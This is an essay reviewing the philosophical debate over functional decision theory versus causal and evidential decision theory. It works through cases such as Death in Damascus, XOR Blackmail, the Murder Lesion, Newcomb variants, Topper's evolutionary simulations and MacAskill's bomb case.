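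"Cheating Death in Damascus" has the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", which is close to the definition Schwarz wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to stick to. But the paper too slips back into talking about what would happen if the agent acted differently, as when it says that she would die and lose $1 if she fled to Aleppo.

The two versions differ most in how the predictor works. In the workshop version, good predictors use the same decision procedure as you, or a similar one. In the journal version, Death may instead own an appointment book that lists where you will be. Levinstein and Soares say that as long as you think the book is reliable, its entries depend on how your decision procedure behaves.

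This lets FDT apply to predictors who don't simulate anyone, but it stretches the idea of subjunctive dependence, since an appointment book computes nothing. Levinstein and Soares add an example where the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. In it, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her decision procedure has no bearing on her eye colour. Many possible predictors fall between these two cases, and Levinstein and Soares concede in a footnote that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

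The 2017 abstract said that EDT and CDT face "fatal" counterexamples and ended with the caveat that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. The published abstract omits the word "fatal" and the caveat. The journal version's conclusion, however, is more explicit about FDT's limits than the earlier one. It says that FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects" without an account of reasoning about tautologies and contradictions, or a reformulation that avoids the need for one.

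### An appointment in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the title story to decision theory in 1978, though *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of it to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

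In Levinstein and Soares's version, you value your life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Death predicted yesterday where you would be, cannot change his plans, and is never wrong. If *p* is your probability of staying, it is also your probability that Death will be in Damascus. The CDT values are:

Stay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Flee: *p* × $1,000 − $1

Suppose you start 90% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But if this makes you confident that you will flee, you will expect Death in Aleppo, and staying will look better.

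Philosophers had already developed a way of handling this. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent treats her own evaluations as evidence. When you notice that fleeing looks better, you have some reason to think you will flee, so you raise that probability a little and work out the values again. If *p* falls to 0.7, staying is worth $300 and fleeing $699. If it then falls to 0.4, staying is worth $600 and fleeing $399, so *p* should rise. Skyrms called such a process one that "seeks the good", since you raise the probability of an act only when it looks better than your current expectation. It comes to rest when the two acts are equally attractive:

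(1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000 − $1

This gives *p* = 0.5005, so you are 50.05% confident that you will stay and 49.95% that you will flee. Each act then looks worth $499.50. Armendt notes that a process with discrete steps can swing back and forth but still settle if the adjustments shrink over time.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what this equilibrium means:

- Joyce holds that you must use any free information before you act, which takes you to the equilibrium, and that you may then pick either city.
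- Arntzenius holds that a rational person is in equilibrium from the start. Levinstein and Soares read him as saying that CDT tells you only what to believe at that point. Armendt reads him as recommending a mixture of the two acts in the same proportions.
- Armendt requires no equilibrium. On his view, CDT gives correct advice at every moment, relative to what you believe at that moment, and if you can see that deliberation will end in a tie you may "just pick".

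Levinstein and Soares object that on Joyce's account you will sometimes pay $1 to flee to a city where you are sure to die. An FDT agent compares dying in Damascus for free with dying in Aleppo for $1, and stays, as does an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same objection with a $1,000 cost of fleeing. They describe a CDT agent who keeps changing his mind, as though Death could predict everything he does except his final decision. The philosophers' models show how the changes of mind can end, which answers that charge. The objection about the wasted dollar remains, but a causal decision theorist can reply that the dollar bought what looked, given your beliefs at the time, like an even chance of survival.

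### Buying a coin

Arif Ahmed published a case in 2014 that makes the loss much larger. In "Dicing with Death", you can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Random Coin, fleeing is now free and the coin costs $1.

Buying the coin gives you an even chance of surviving, so it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 under all three theories. Under EDT and FDT, going to either city without the coin is worth nothing, so you should buy it. Under CDT, the values of going to the two cities without the coin always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. Buying the coin is therefore never the best choice under CDT, and someone who follows CDT goes without it and dies.

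Ahmed defended EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book published the same year (see the review by Weirich, 2015). Levinstein and Soares took this evidentialist's argument against CDT and used it to support FDT, a rival to both theories.

One reply is that you could randomise for free. If you can toss a coin in your head, there is no reason to buy one. Levinstein and Soares block this by stipulating that Death can predict your mental coin, which only looks random to you. The post *Dicing with death*, on Schwarz's blog, shows how much depends on this stipulation. It compares average results when survival is worth 10 and death 0, on the usual view that CDT leaves you undecided between the cities:

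| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how your indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee, if she buys the coin |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0, if she goes to Aleppo |
| Only how your indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of these situations but worse in Ahmed's, for which the post offers a further defence. If Death can foresee how your indecision will end, being undecided is deadly and any definite choice looks better, so CDT does not recommend indecision after all. It doesn't recommend buying the coin either, because once you are sure you will buy it, going straight to a city looks just as safe and costs nothing. No choice is stable, and perhaps decision theory gives no answer here.

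The post admits that this is awkward, but adds a case to make it easier to accept. Suppose you must give up both arms to get the coin. If you are confident that you will do so, you should think that you could have kept your arms and had the same chance of survival.

In another post, Schwarz is less comfortable with a theory that gives no answer in some cases. He would like decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent that cover as many cases as possible, which is very close to what Soares and Fallenstein wanted. He is not sure what to say about problems that have no equilibrium. Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion would help causal decision theorists with some unstable cases, but not with Ahmed's, and also calls pure instability an open problem.

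The longest defence of CDT on this point is *On Dicing with Death* (2018), Yucheng Lu's undergraduate philosophy dissertation at the London School of Economics. Lu cites the workshop paper and Yudkowsky and Soares among the few works that had responded to Ahmed, and complains that most of them took Ahmed's conclusion for granted.

Lu first argues that the story may not be coherent. If your deliberation ends in a tie, even you cannot know what you will do, so it is unclear how Death could. He might extrapolate from your past behaviour, but you have never met him before. He might simulate your reasoning, but according to Lu a perfect simulation would only reach the same tie. This seems to overlook whatever breaks the tie in you. A simulation detailed enough to include it would break the tie in the same way. Similarly, anyone who copied a computer program along with the starting value of its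 random-number generator could predict its "random" choices exactly.

Lu also suggests that people who want to buy the coin have confused two situations. In the first, a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties watches your muscles and face to see where you will kick. You have a gadget that randomises your kick at the last moment and leaves a small scar. You should clearly use it, and CDT agrees, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction. In the second, he predicts your kick when you step onto the pitch, closes his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget would then only give you a scar, and that Ahmed's case is like this one.

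The two cases show exactly what distinction CDT makes, but the second will not persuade anyone who wanted to buy the coin. If ordinary kicks fail 99% of the time against a goalkeeper with his eyes closed, and randomised kicks fail half the time, that person will want the randomising gadget too. Lu accepts that CDT agents would do badly if the case is genuine and they cannot randomise for free, but blames the situation.

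### A letter about termites

The paper's main case against EDT is XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"). It comes from alignment research, where Soares and Fallenstein devised it in 2015. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. You then receive a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest and accurate predictor who has found out whether the rumour is true. She sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay.

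If you pay, you almost certainly have no termites, and if you refuse, you almost certainly do. So EDT values paying at about −$1,000 and refusing at about −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. But paying affects when you get letters, not whether you have termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

Suppose one house in ten has termites and the predictor is never wrong. People who would pay lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000. (Levinstein and Soares's own sum, which the workshop version lacks, would put the loss from paying at $101,000 because it includes the $1,000 even when no letter arrives, but it still favors refusing.) An evidentialist can answer that you are choosing as someone who has a letter, not on behalf of everyone, and that among people with letters, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000.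 Evidentialists make the same comparison in Newcomb's problem, but it is less attractive here because people who would pay get letters only when their houses are healthy, and people who would refuse get them only when their houses are infested.

Levinstein and Soares prefer the case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence does not help EDT here, which is much the same reason Soares and Fallenstein had. MIRI went further and said that nobody can modify EDT to escape the case in the ways that make it smoke in the lesion case. That seems too strong, because Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement would stop EDT from paying. If you have decided to pay, you expect no termites, and keeping the $1,000 then looks better, so paying is not ratifiable. If you have decided to refuse, you expect termites, and paying would only add to the loss, so refusing is ratifiable. The drawback, as before, is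 that the requirement also makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Climbing Olympus

Levinstein and Soares accept that some version of CDT might be able to recommend Ahmed's coin. Death on Olympus is meant to rule out any such solution. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where you will be. Escaping him is worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501, or $500 after the cost of the climb.

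| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT, with or without equilibria, recommends climbing, whatever you believe about Death's location. Yet Death will be wherever you go, so the cities are worth $0 to you and Olympus is worth $500. EDT and FDT agents both climb. Levinstein and Soares say that only FDT agents do so for the right reason, which is that Death's location depends on the output of the agent's algorithm.

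The case does close off the escape, but it isn't as neutral as they suggest. Without Damascus, it is Newcomb's problem with different sums. Aleppo is always better than Olympus, by $1 or by $500, and the predictor favours people who choose Olympus. A philosopher who already accepts that two-boxers end up poorer has no new reason to give up dominance here. The extra city makes the CDT agent's choice unstable, since she cannot settle on either city, and the setting may make her loss more vivid. Lu recommends that causal decision theorists accept the counterintuitive results in many such cases.

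### The button and the lesion

Levinstein and Soares end with two examples that Andy Egan published in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT. In one, Psychopath Button, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares think that Joyce's version of CDT handles this nearly correctly, since deliberation leaves you almost certain not to press. Their FDT agent never presses, because they take being a psychopath to be a matter of what you would do in various circumstances, which your algorithm determines.

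Murder Lesion is harder for FDT. You are deciding whether to shoot the despot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. 20% of people have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but ruins their aim. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of those shooters miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and all of those shooters hit.

If you ignore what your choice indicates about whether you have the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 under EDT, which recommends against it. The more confident you are that you will shoot, the more likely you think it is that you have the lesion, and CDT values the two acts equally when that probability reaches 0.25. Levinstein and Soares say that CDT agents will therefore shoot 25% of the time however strong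 the correlation is, but that holds only when the lesion and shooting are perfectly correlated. With the figures above, the equilibrium probability of shooting is about 32%. With a perfect correlation, a CDT agent who shoots 25% of the time averages −7.5, and someone who never shoots gets 0.

Armendt defends CDT against Egan's original example, in which Mary considers shooting a rival. Egan said that CDT recommends shooting and that shooting is irrational. Armendt replies that CDT recommends shooting only while Mary believes she lacks the lesion that would make her miss. Once she is inclined to shoot, she believes she has the lesion, and CDT recommends refraining. Egan applied the earlier advice to the later beliefs. If Mary then becomes confident that she will refrain, she has reason to think she would hit after all. The intuition that she must refrain therefore depends on stopping her deliberation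 after one step. This is a good answer to Egan, but it doesn't address the complaint that CDT agents do worse on average.

That complaint causes trouble for FDT as well. As in TDT's treatment of the smoking lesion, the lesion cannot alter the output of a fixed function, so it must instead affect whether the person acts on FDT's advice. Levinstein and Soares imagine that everyone is wired with a tendency either to shoot or to hold back, and that the lesion affects which. With probability *y*, the wiring takes over. Otherwise, the person does what FDT recommends. FDT's advice matters only in the remaining cases, where 20% of people have the lesion, so advising them to shoot adds

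(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*

FDT therefore recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than those who refrain, but they attribute this to factors that an agent cannot change by following FDT.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" is probably right about its version of the case, but it does not treat CDT equally. A causal decision theorist who knows that her reasoning, not the lesion, controls her action can also put the probability of the lesion at 0.2 and shoot. The two theories then agree, so the case no longer favours FDT. The case also shows how much FDT's verdicts depend on the graph someone draws. A footnote allows that psychopathy could work like the lesion, controlling acts without going through the agent's reasoning. If so, FDT might recommend pressing the button in Egan's case.

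### The ostrich without Newcomb

Levinstein returned to EDT, this time without arguing for FDT, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), written with the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. David Lewis had said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since it favours good news over good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example to use.

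The argument in "Cheating Death in Damascus" depends on theories from both groups. FDT recommends one-boxing because the prediction depends on your decision procedure, and Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends it because you would have wanted to bind yourself to it in advance. Whether or not either theory is right, neither recommends one-boxing because it would be good news. So the fact that EDT also recommends one-boxing cannot show that it recommends acting like an ostrich. The paper treats FDT as a known position that a philosophical argument has to allow for, though one of the paper's authors had helped to introduce it.

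Isaacs and Levinstein give a better example. A prisoner, John, has captors who have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

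If he does not pay, torture is 90% likely given the light. If he pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light earlier, in which case it is weaker evidence. In a version where the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, so that no two experiences are alike, the probability of torture if he pays is 0.4725 / 0.545, or about 87%. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although the coin has already landed and payers are tortured exactly as often as everyone else. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his dollar.

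The light's brightness varies in order to meet an objection from the theory of self-locating belief, which concerns what you should believe when you are unsure where or when you are. On one minority view, when John sees a red light now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. If the brightness didn't vary, torture would be about 84% likely on that view whether he paid or not, so he would have no reason to pay. With varying brightness, all the major views give the figures above.

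Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the same charge less strongly, because it needs an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself. The tickle defence does not help EDT in his case, because his choice matters, not any urge he feels beforehand. Ahmed has argued that a theory deserves the name "ostrich" only if it recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein say that paying is a mistake whatever we call it. They concede that requiring acts to be ratifiable would probably stop John from paying, but they reject the requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act, as in Death in Damascus if you cannot randomise.

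## Whether the richer agent is the more rational one

Many of the arguments for FDT compare what its followers earn with what followers of other theories earn. Alignment researchers call earning more "winning". Philosophers call this comparison the "why ain'cha rich" argument, after the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Alignment researchers adopted both the argument and the taunt. In an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, an imaginary one-boxer asks the question of a two-boxer, who blames Omega for rewarding "only people with irrational dispositions".

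### Riches reserved for the irrational

David Lewis gave the two-boxers' standard answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that they never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The riches "were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational act brings the money.

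James Joyce gave the same answer in 1999, and his version of the problem makes it more persuasive. A psychologist who predicts people very well stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put a million dollars into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise. Refusing the bill plainly doesn't change your balance. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce holds that we shouldn't think less of an agent because she is in a situation where being rational leaves people worse off.

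Lewis hoped that one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that they need not, because the story is contradictory if EDT is the standard of rationality. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people who make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers will find the million, so EDT recommends taking one box. If it is taking both, two-boxers will find the million, so EDT recommends taking both. If EDT rates the two choices equally, the predictor leaves nothing, which makes taking both better by $1,000, so EDT does not rate them equally.

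A follower of EDT therefore cannot expect, while choosing, that the choice she considers irrational will make her rich, because expecting this would make the choice rational by her standard. So she can consistently deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and the two-boxer can consistently assert it. Lewis regretfully called this "a standoff".

Someone had suggested in discussion that the predictor could perhaps reward one-boxing without making it rational for an EDT agent who is certain that she will take both boxes, because she cannot work out the value of taking one. Lewis answered that if she is certain what she will do, she is no longer deliberating. The same undefined value arises for a program that can read its own code and must choose between $5 and $10, but Lewis's answer fits such a program less well than it fits people.

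*Richness and rationality*, a later philosophical paper, also concludes that the argument leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved. It lists Terry Horgan on Lewis's side, even though Horgan favours taking one box. Alignment writers have sometimes made Lewis's position sound weaker than it is. One summary said that evidential agents only "seem to win". A comment on Arbital corrected this by explaining that, on Lewis's view, they really do win, because the predictor has arranged to enrich people who choose as they do.

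Other causal decision theorists object to the comparison itself. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner at which people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence about which group chooses more rationally, because the two groups had different options. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops the point through a debate between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if you repeatedly face the same choice and make it the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, and eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth you create, not how much you have. By that standard, a two-boxer's $1,000 can count for more than a one-boxer's million,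 because only the $1,000 was added by the person's choice.

### What to vary in the experiment

Preston Greene, an academic philosopher, diagnoses the standoff in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He thinks we should test decision theories roughly as a pharmaceutical researcher tests drugs, by changing one thing, holding other things constant and seeing what happens. The tests are thought experiments, but he gives their results more weight than axioms.

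Greene follows the example of the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so players who follow it should match half the time. Real people do much better, because a large majority say heads. Schelling thought that players need some rule to do better than chance, and that the best rule they can find is rational, however it is justified.

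To run such an experiment on Newcomb's problem, we first have to say how the world is, and Nozick said only what the agent believes. He gave her "enormous confidence" in the predictor, from which nothing follows about what anyone earns. Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's beliefs match the real chances. Then we must decide what to vary:

- If we vary the act and hold constant everything it does not cause, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they would otherwise have got.
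- If we vary the decision theory, starting before the predictor has made her prediction, people whose theory recommends one box usually get a million, and the others usually get a thousand.

Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's account someone can take one box and still agree with causal decision theorists that only causes matter. EDT corresponds to an experiment that varies the act without holding the prediction constant, and so records the average earnings of people who made each choice.

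The differences are clearest in Drescher's version of the problem, where both boxes are transparent and the predictor considers only what you would do on finding both full. These are the payoffs:

| What you see | You take box B only | You take both |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

If we vary the act, taking both is $1,000 better in each row. The evidential experiment gives the same result, because once you can see into box B, your choice is no longer evidence about what is there. Now vary the theory, with a 99% reliable predictor, and suppose that everyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000. The average earnings are:

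Theory that takes only a full box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Theory that takes both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

In a footnote, Greene says that anyone who thinks we can vary only the act will be baffled by "the many seemingly intelligent people working in fields related to artificial intelligence" who take one box in this problem. He reports that Frank Arntzenius called such people "insane". Schwarz used the same word on his blog for what FDT recommends in it. Greene adds that one-boxers who are baffled by intelligent philosophers taking both boxes in the ordinary problem make the same mistake in reverse.

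Arntzenius dismisses the "why ain'cha rich" objection to CDT in *No Regrets* (2007), but alignment researchers still found something to use in the paper. He argues there that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. In his example, Mary plays against a 90% reliable predictor, with a possible $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other. Evidential decision theory values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2, so she enters a request for the opaque box. She will see what is in the boxes before anyone acts on her request. She knows in advance that, whatever she sees, she will then think that taking both would have been worth $1 more.

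Yudkowsky and Soares cite Arntzenius when they object that an EDT agent can expect to be worse off for learning more. If the boxes in Newcomb's problem were transparent, she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what they contain. They present this as a reason to adopt FDT, although Arntzenius had shown that CDT also passes his test in Newcomb's problem.

Greene varies theories because he thinks it would be odd if a person's rationality kept her from her goals, as lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can. He also rejects the reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, because she pays for one-boxing whether or not it is rational. Some readers attribute the reply to Lewis, but Greene takes Lewis to mean only that the predictor rewards one-boxing, which Lewis considers irrational. Greene thinks that people who judge acts should accept that rational agents sometimes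 end up poorer, but many causal decision theorists do accept that. He has given a better description of what the two sides disagree about, but a two-boxer can still say that a theory of choice should judge acts.

Greene then tests the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, and finds none of them entirely satisfactory. His objection to Meacham's cohesive decision theory is new. The theory recommends smoking in the lesion case only in its causal form. In Newcomb's problem, the advice of that form depends on the probability *q* that the agent would assign, if she had no evidence at all, to living before the prediction. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a strategy of taking one box gains about *q* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the agent should adopt it only if *q* is above about 0.001. It is hard to say what *q* would be for someone with no evidence about the date.

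Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it does not depend on causation or time. He cites two MIRI manuscripts and thanks Soares and Levinstein for their comments. But his own causal experiment cannot cover every case that FDT does. If someone made the prediction before you were born, the theory you adopt cannot affect it. An FDT agent still takes one box in that case, but Greene says that studying it means studying whatever produced you, not your rationality.

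### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use a more personal example to argue for judging theories by success. They say that whatever theory you hold, you should be glad to hear that your daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse.

One can easily invent a situation in which a silly theory does best. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which tells you to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way.

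Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies. First, we already know that alphabetical decision theory gives bad advice in nearly every other case, so we can explain away its one success, whereas the general merit of FDT is in dispute. Second, the alphabetical predictor bases its payout on how people reach their decisions, while Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

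Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem that pays agents for following EDT is therefore unfair, as is one that punishes them for acting rationally in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

They admit that they have no exact definition of a fair game. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. The game seems rigged, even though the punishment depends on what people do and not on how they decide. They would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes anyone who does the same as a copy of the CDT agent, but they do not know how to make such substitutions in general.

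Greene has a similar condition, "theory-extensionality", which requires that the rewards not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. He compares violating this condition to testing a flu drug after someone has poisoned every patient who received it. His condition is weaker than theirs, since it allows rewards that depend on what an agent would do in some other problem. He suspects that no theory does best in every problem that meets his condition.

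In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the word "depends" is ambiguous in the definition of a fair problem. If the outcome can depend on the agent's behaviour merely evidentially, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it must depend on what would happen if she acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but thought it was tailored to FDT. He knew of no neutral definition on which FDT always does best.

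This is a strong objection, and Yudkowsky and Soares use very similar reasoning themselves. When causal decision theorists appeal to dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance cannot settle which theory is right, because each theory has its own notion of dominance, which depends on what the theory holds constant when the agent imagines acting differently. The same seems to be true of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares can still reasonably complain about a predictor who punishes people for following FDT, but they need a definition of fairness that excludes this predictor and includes Newcomb's problem without assuming FDT's view of what depends on what.

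In the comments on his report, Schwarz proposed a different test, which compares how well each theory does in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. For example, someone looking at a full box B gets $1,001,000 by following CDT and $1,000,000 by following FDT. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, and that he could not prove his test was the right one.

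### A demon who pays two-boxers

In 2022 Schwarz gave his objection a concrete form with Newcomb's Revenge, the case of the demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from the demon. If each predictor is right about you, you leave with:

| Your habit in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
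|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone equally likely to meet Newcomb's predictor or the demon can expect $500,500 if she is a one-boxer and $501,000 if she is a two-boxer. One-boxing is the more profitable habit only if the chance of meeting the demon is below about 49.97%.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a mind reader who pays people for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and called such cases unfair because they reward behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference between these cases and Newcomb's problem, since in both a predictor gives a million dollars to people she believes to have a certain disposition. A defender of FDT will answer that in Newcomb's problem you can show the right disposition by what you do now, whereas nothing you do in front of the demon makes any difference. But a two-boxer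 thinks that nothing you do in Newcomb's problem affects the million either, so this reply only persuades people who already reject CDT.

A commenter on Schwarz's blog gave the more practical answer in April 2023 that such demons are rare and situations like Newcomb's problem are common. Hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy in other situations, but people constantly judge your character to decide whether to trust you with something, and you do well if you are the kind of person who gives up some money rather than abuse their trust.

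This seems right about ordinary life, and it is a good reason to want to be trustworthy. It also changes the claim, because the one-boxers' advantage then depends on how often we meet each kind of predictor. In a world with more demons, the same argument would favour two-boxing.

### Theories in competition

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by simulation. Populations of agents following different decision theories played games for points. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, with high scorers more likely to do so, and 1% died, with low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

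The first game was a Prisoner's Dilemma among 10,000 agents. Mutual cooperation paid 7 each and mutual defection 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got 1. A third of the agents followed CDT and always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal said "FDT" and otherwise defected. In the first generation, the expected scores were:

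| Opponent | FDT agent | CDT agent | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 3.85 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperator | 9.85 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| FDT agent | 6.70 | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Average | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

The FDT agents did slightly worse than the CDT agents against the first two kinds of opponent, because they sometimes cooperated by mistake. Their whole advantage came from meeting each other. They took over the population, even from a small minority, as long as there were mutations. With no mutations, a starting ratio of about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent stayed roughly the same. The signal also had to be accurate enough. At 60% accuracy or below, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than the CDT agents, but at around 65% they began to win.

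Topper's second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents, a predictor who was right 99% of the time, and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, and a CDT agent expects 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. The FDT agents quickly took over. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxing pays more on average when the large prize is more than *p* / (2*p* − 1) times the small one. This threshold is about 1.01 at 99% accuracy and 3 at 60%. When Topper picked the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT dominated in three of six runs. When one-boxing does not pay more, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the theories tie.

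The arithmetic is correct, but a two-boxer could have predicted the result. Selection in the model depends on an agent's total score, including what it gains because others expect it to cooperate or to take one box. In Greene's terms, Topper varied the theory rather than the act, and Lewis never denied that one-boxers would end up richer in that experiment. The model does show that FDT agents can profit from fairly unreliable predictors. It provides much less evidence about how they compare with EDT agents, whom Topper left out of the contests on the grounds that EDT is unpopular. EDT agents could also have cooperated with each other in the first game.

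Topper's third game relies on a more doubtful assumption. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 in the first round and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the target. The population ends up about 78% FDT. But Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when they estimated the average, because CDT treats their choices as independent of its own. CDT tells an agent to assume that she does not influence the other guesses, but she can still forecast them. If the CDT agents had forecast one another's guesses correctly, they and the FDT agents would all have guessed 20, which would have been the target. Topper concedes that the agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow" but expects that CDT agents would still lose if they were modelled better.

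## MacAskill's bomb case and what a decision theory is for

The philosopher Will MacAskill built his main objection to FDT around one person's disaster, which an average can hide. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly to explain why academic decision theorists did not take the theory seriously, though he added that he was not much of a decision theorist himself.

### A bomb in plain view

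You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the only person alive in the universe, your life is happy, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

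An FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and then there would be no bomb and no need to spend $100. Let *D* be how bad it would be to burn to death, in dollars. The costs are:

| | Expected cost, before the prediction | Cost with the bomb in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × D | D |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

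Before the prediction, taking Left is the cheaper policy unless *D* is more than $100 / 10⁻²⁴, or 10²⁶ dollars. That is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output, so almost anyone who ever accepts a small risk to save money should prefer this policy. The FDT agent still uses the first column when she can see the bomb, whereas CDT and EDT agents use the second column and pay the $100.

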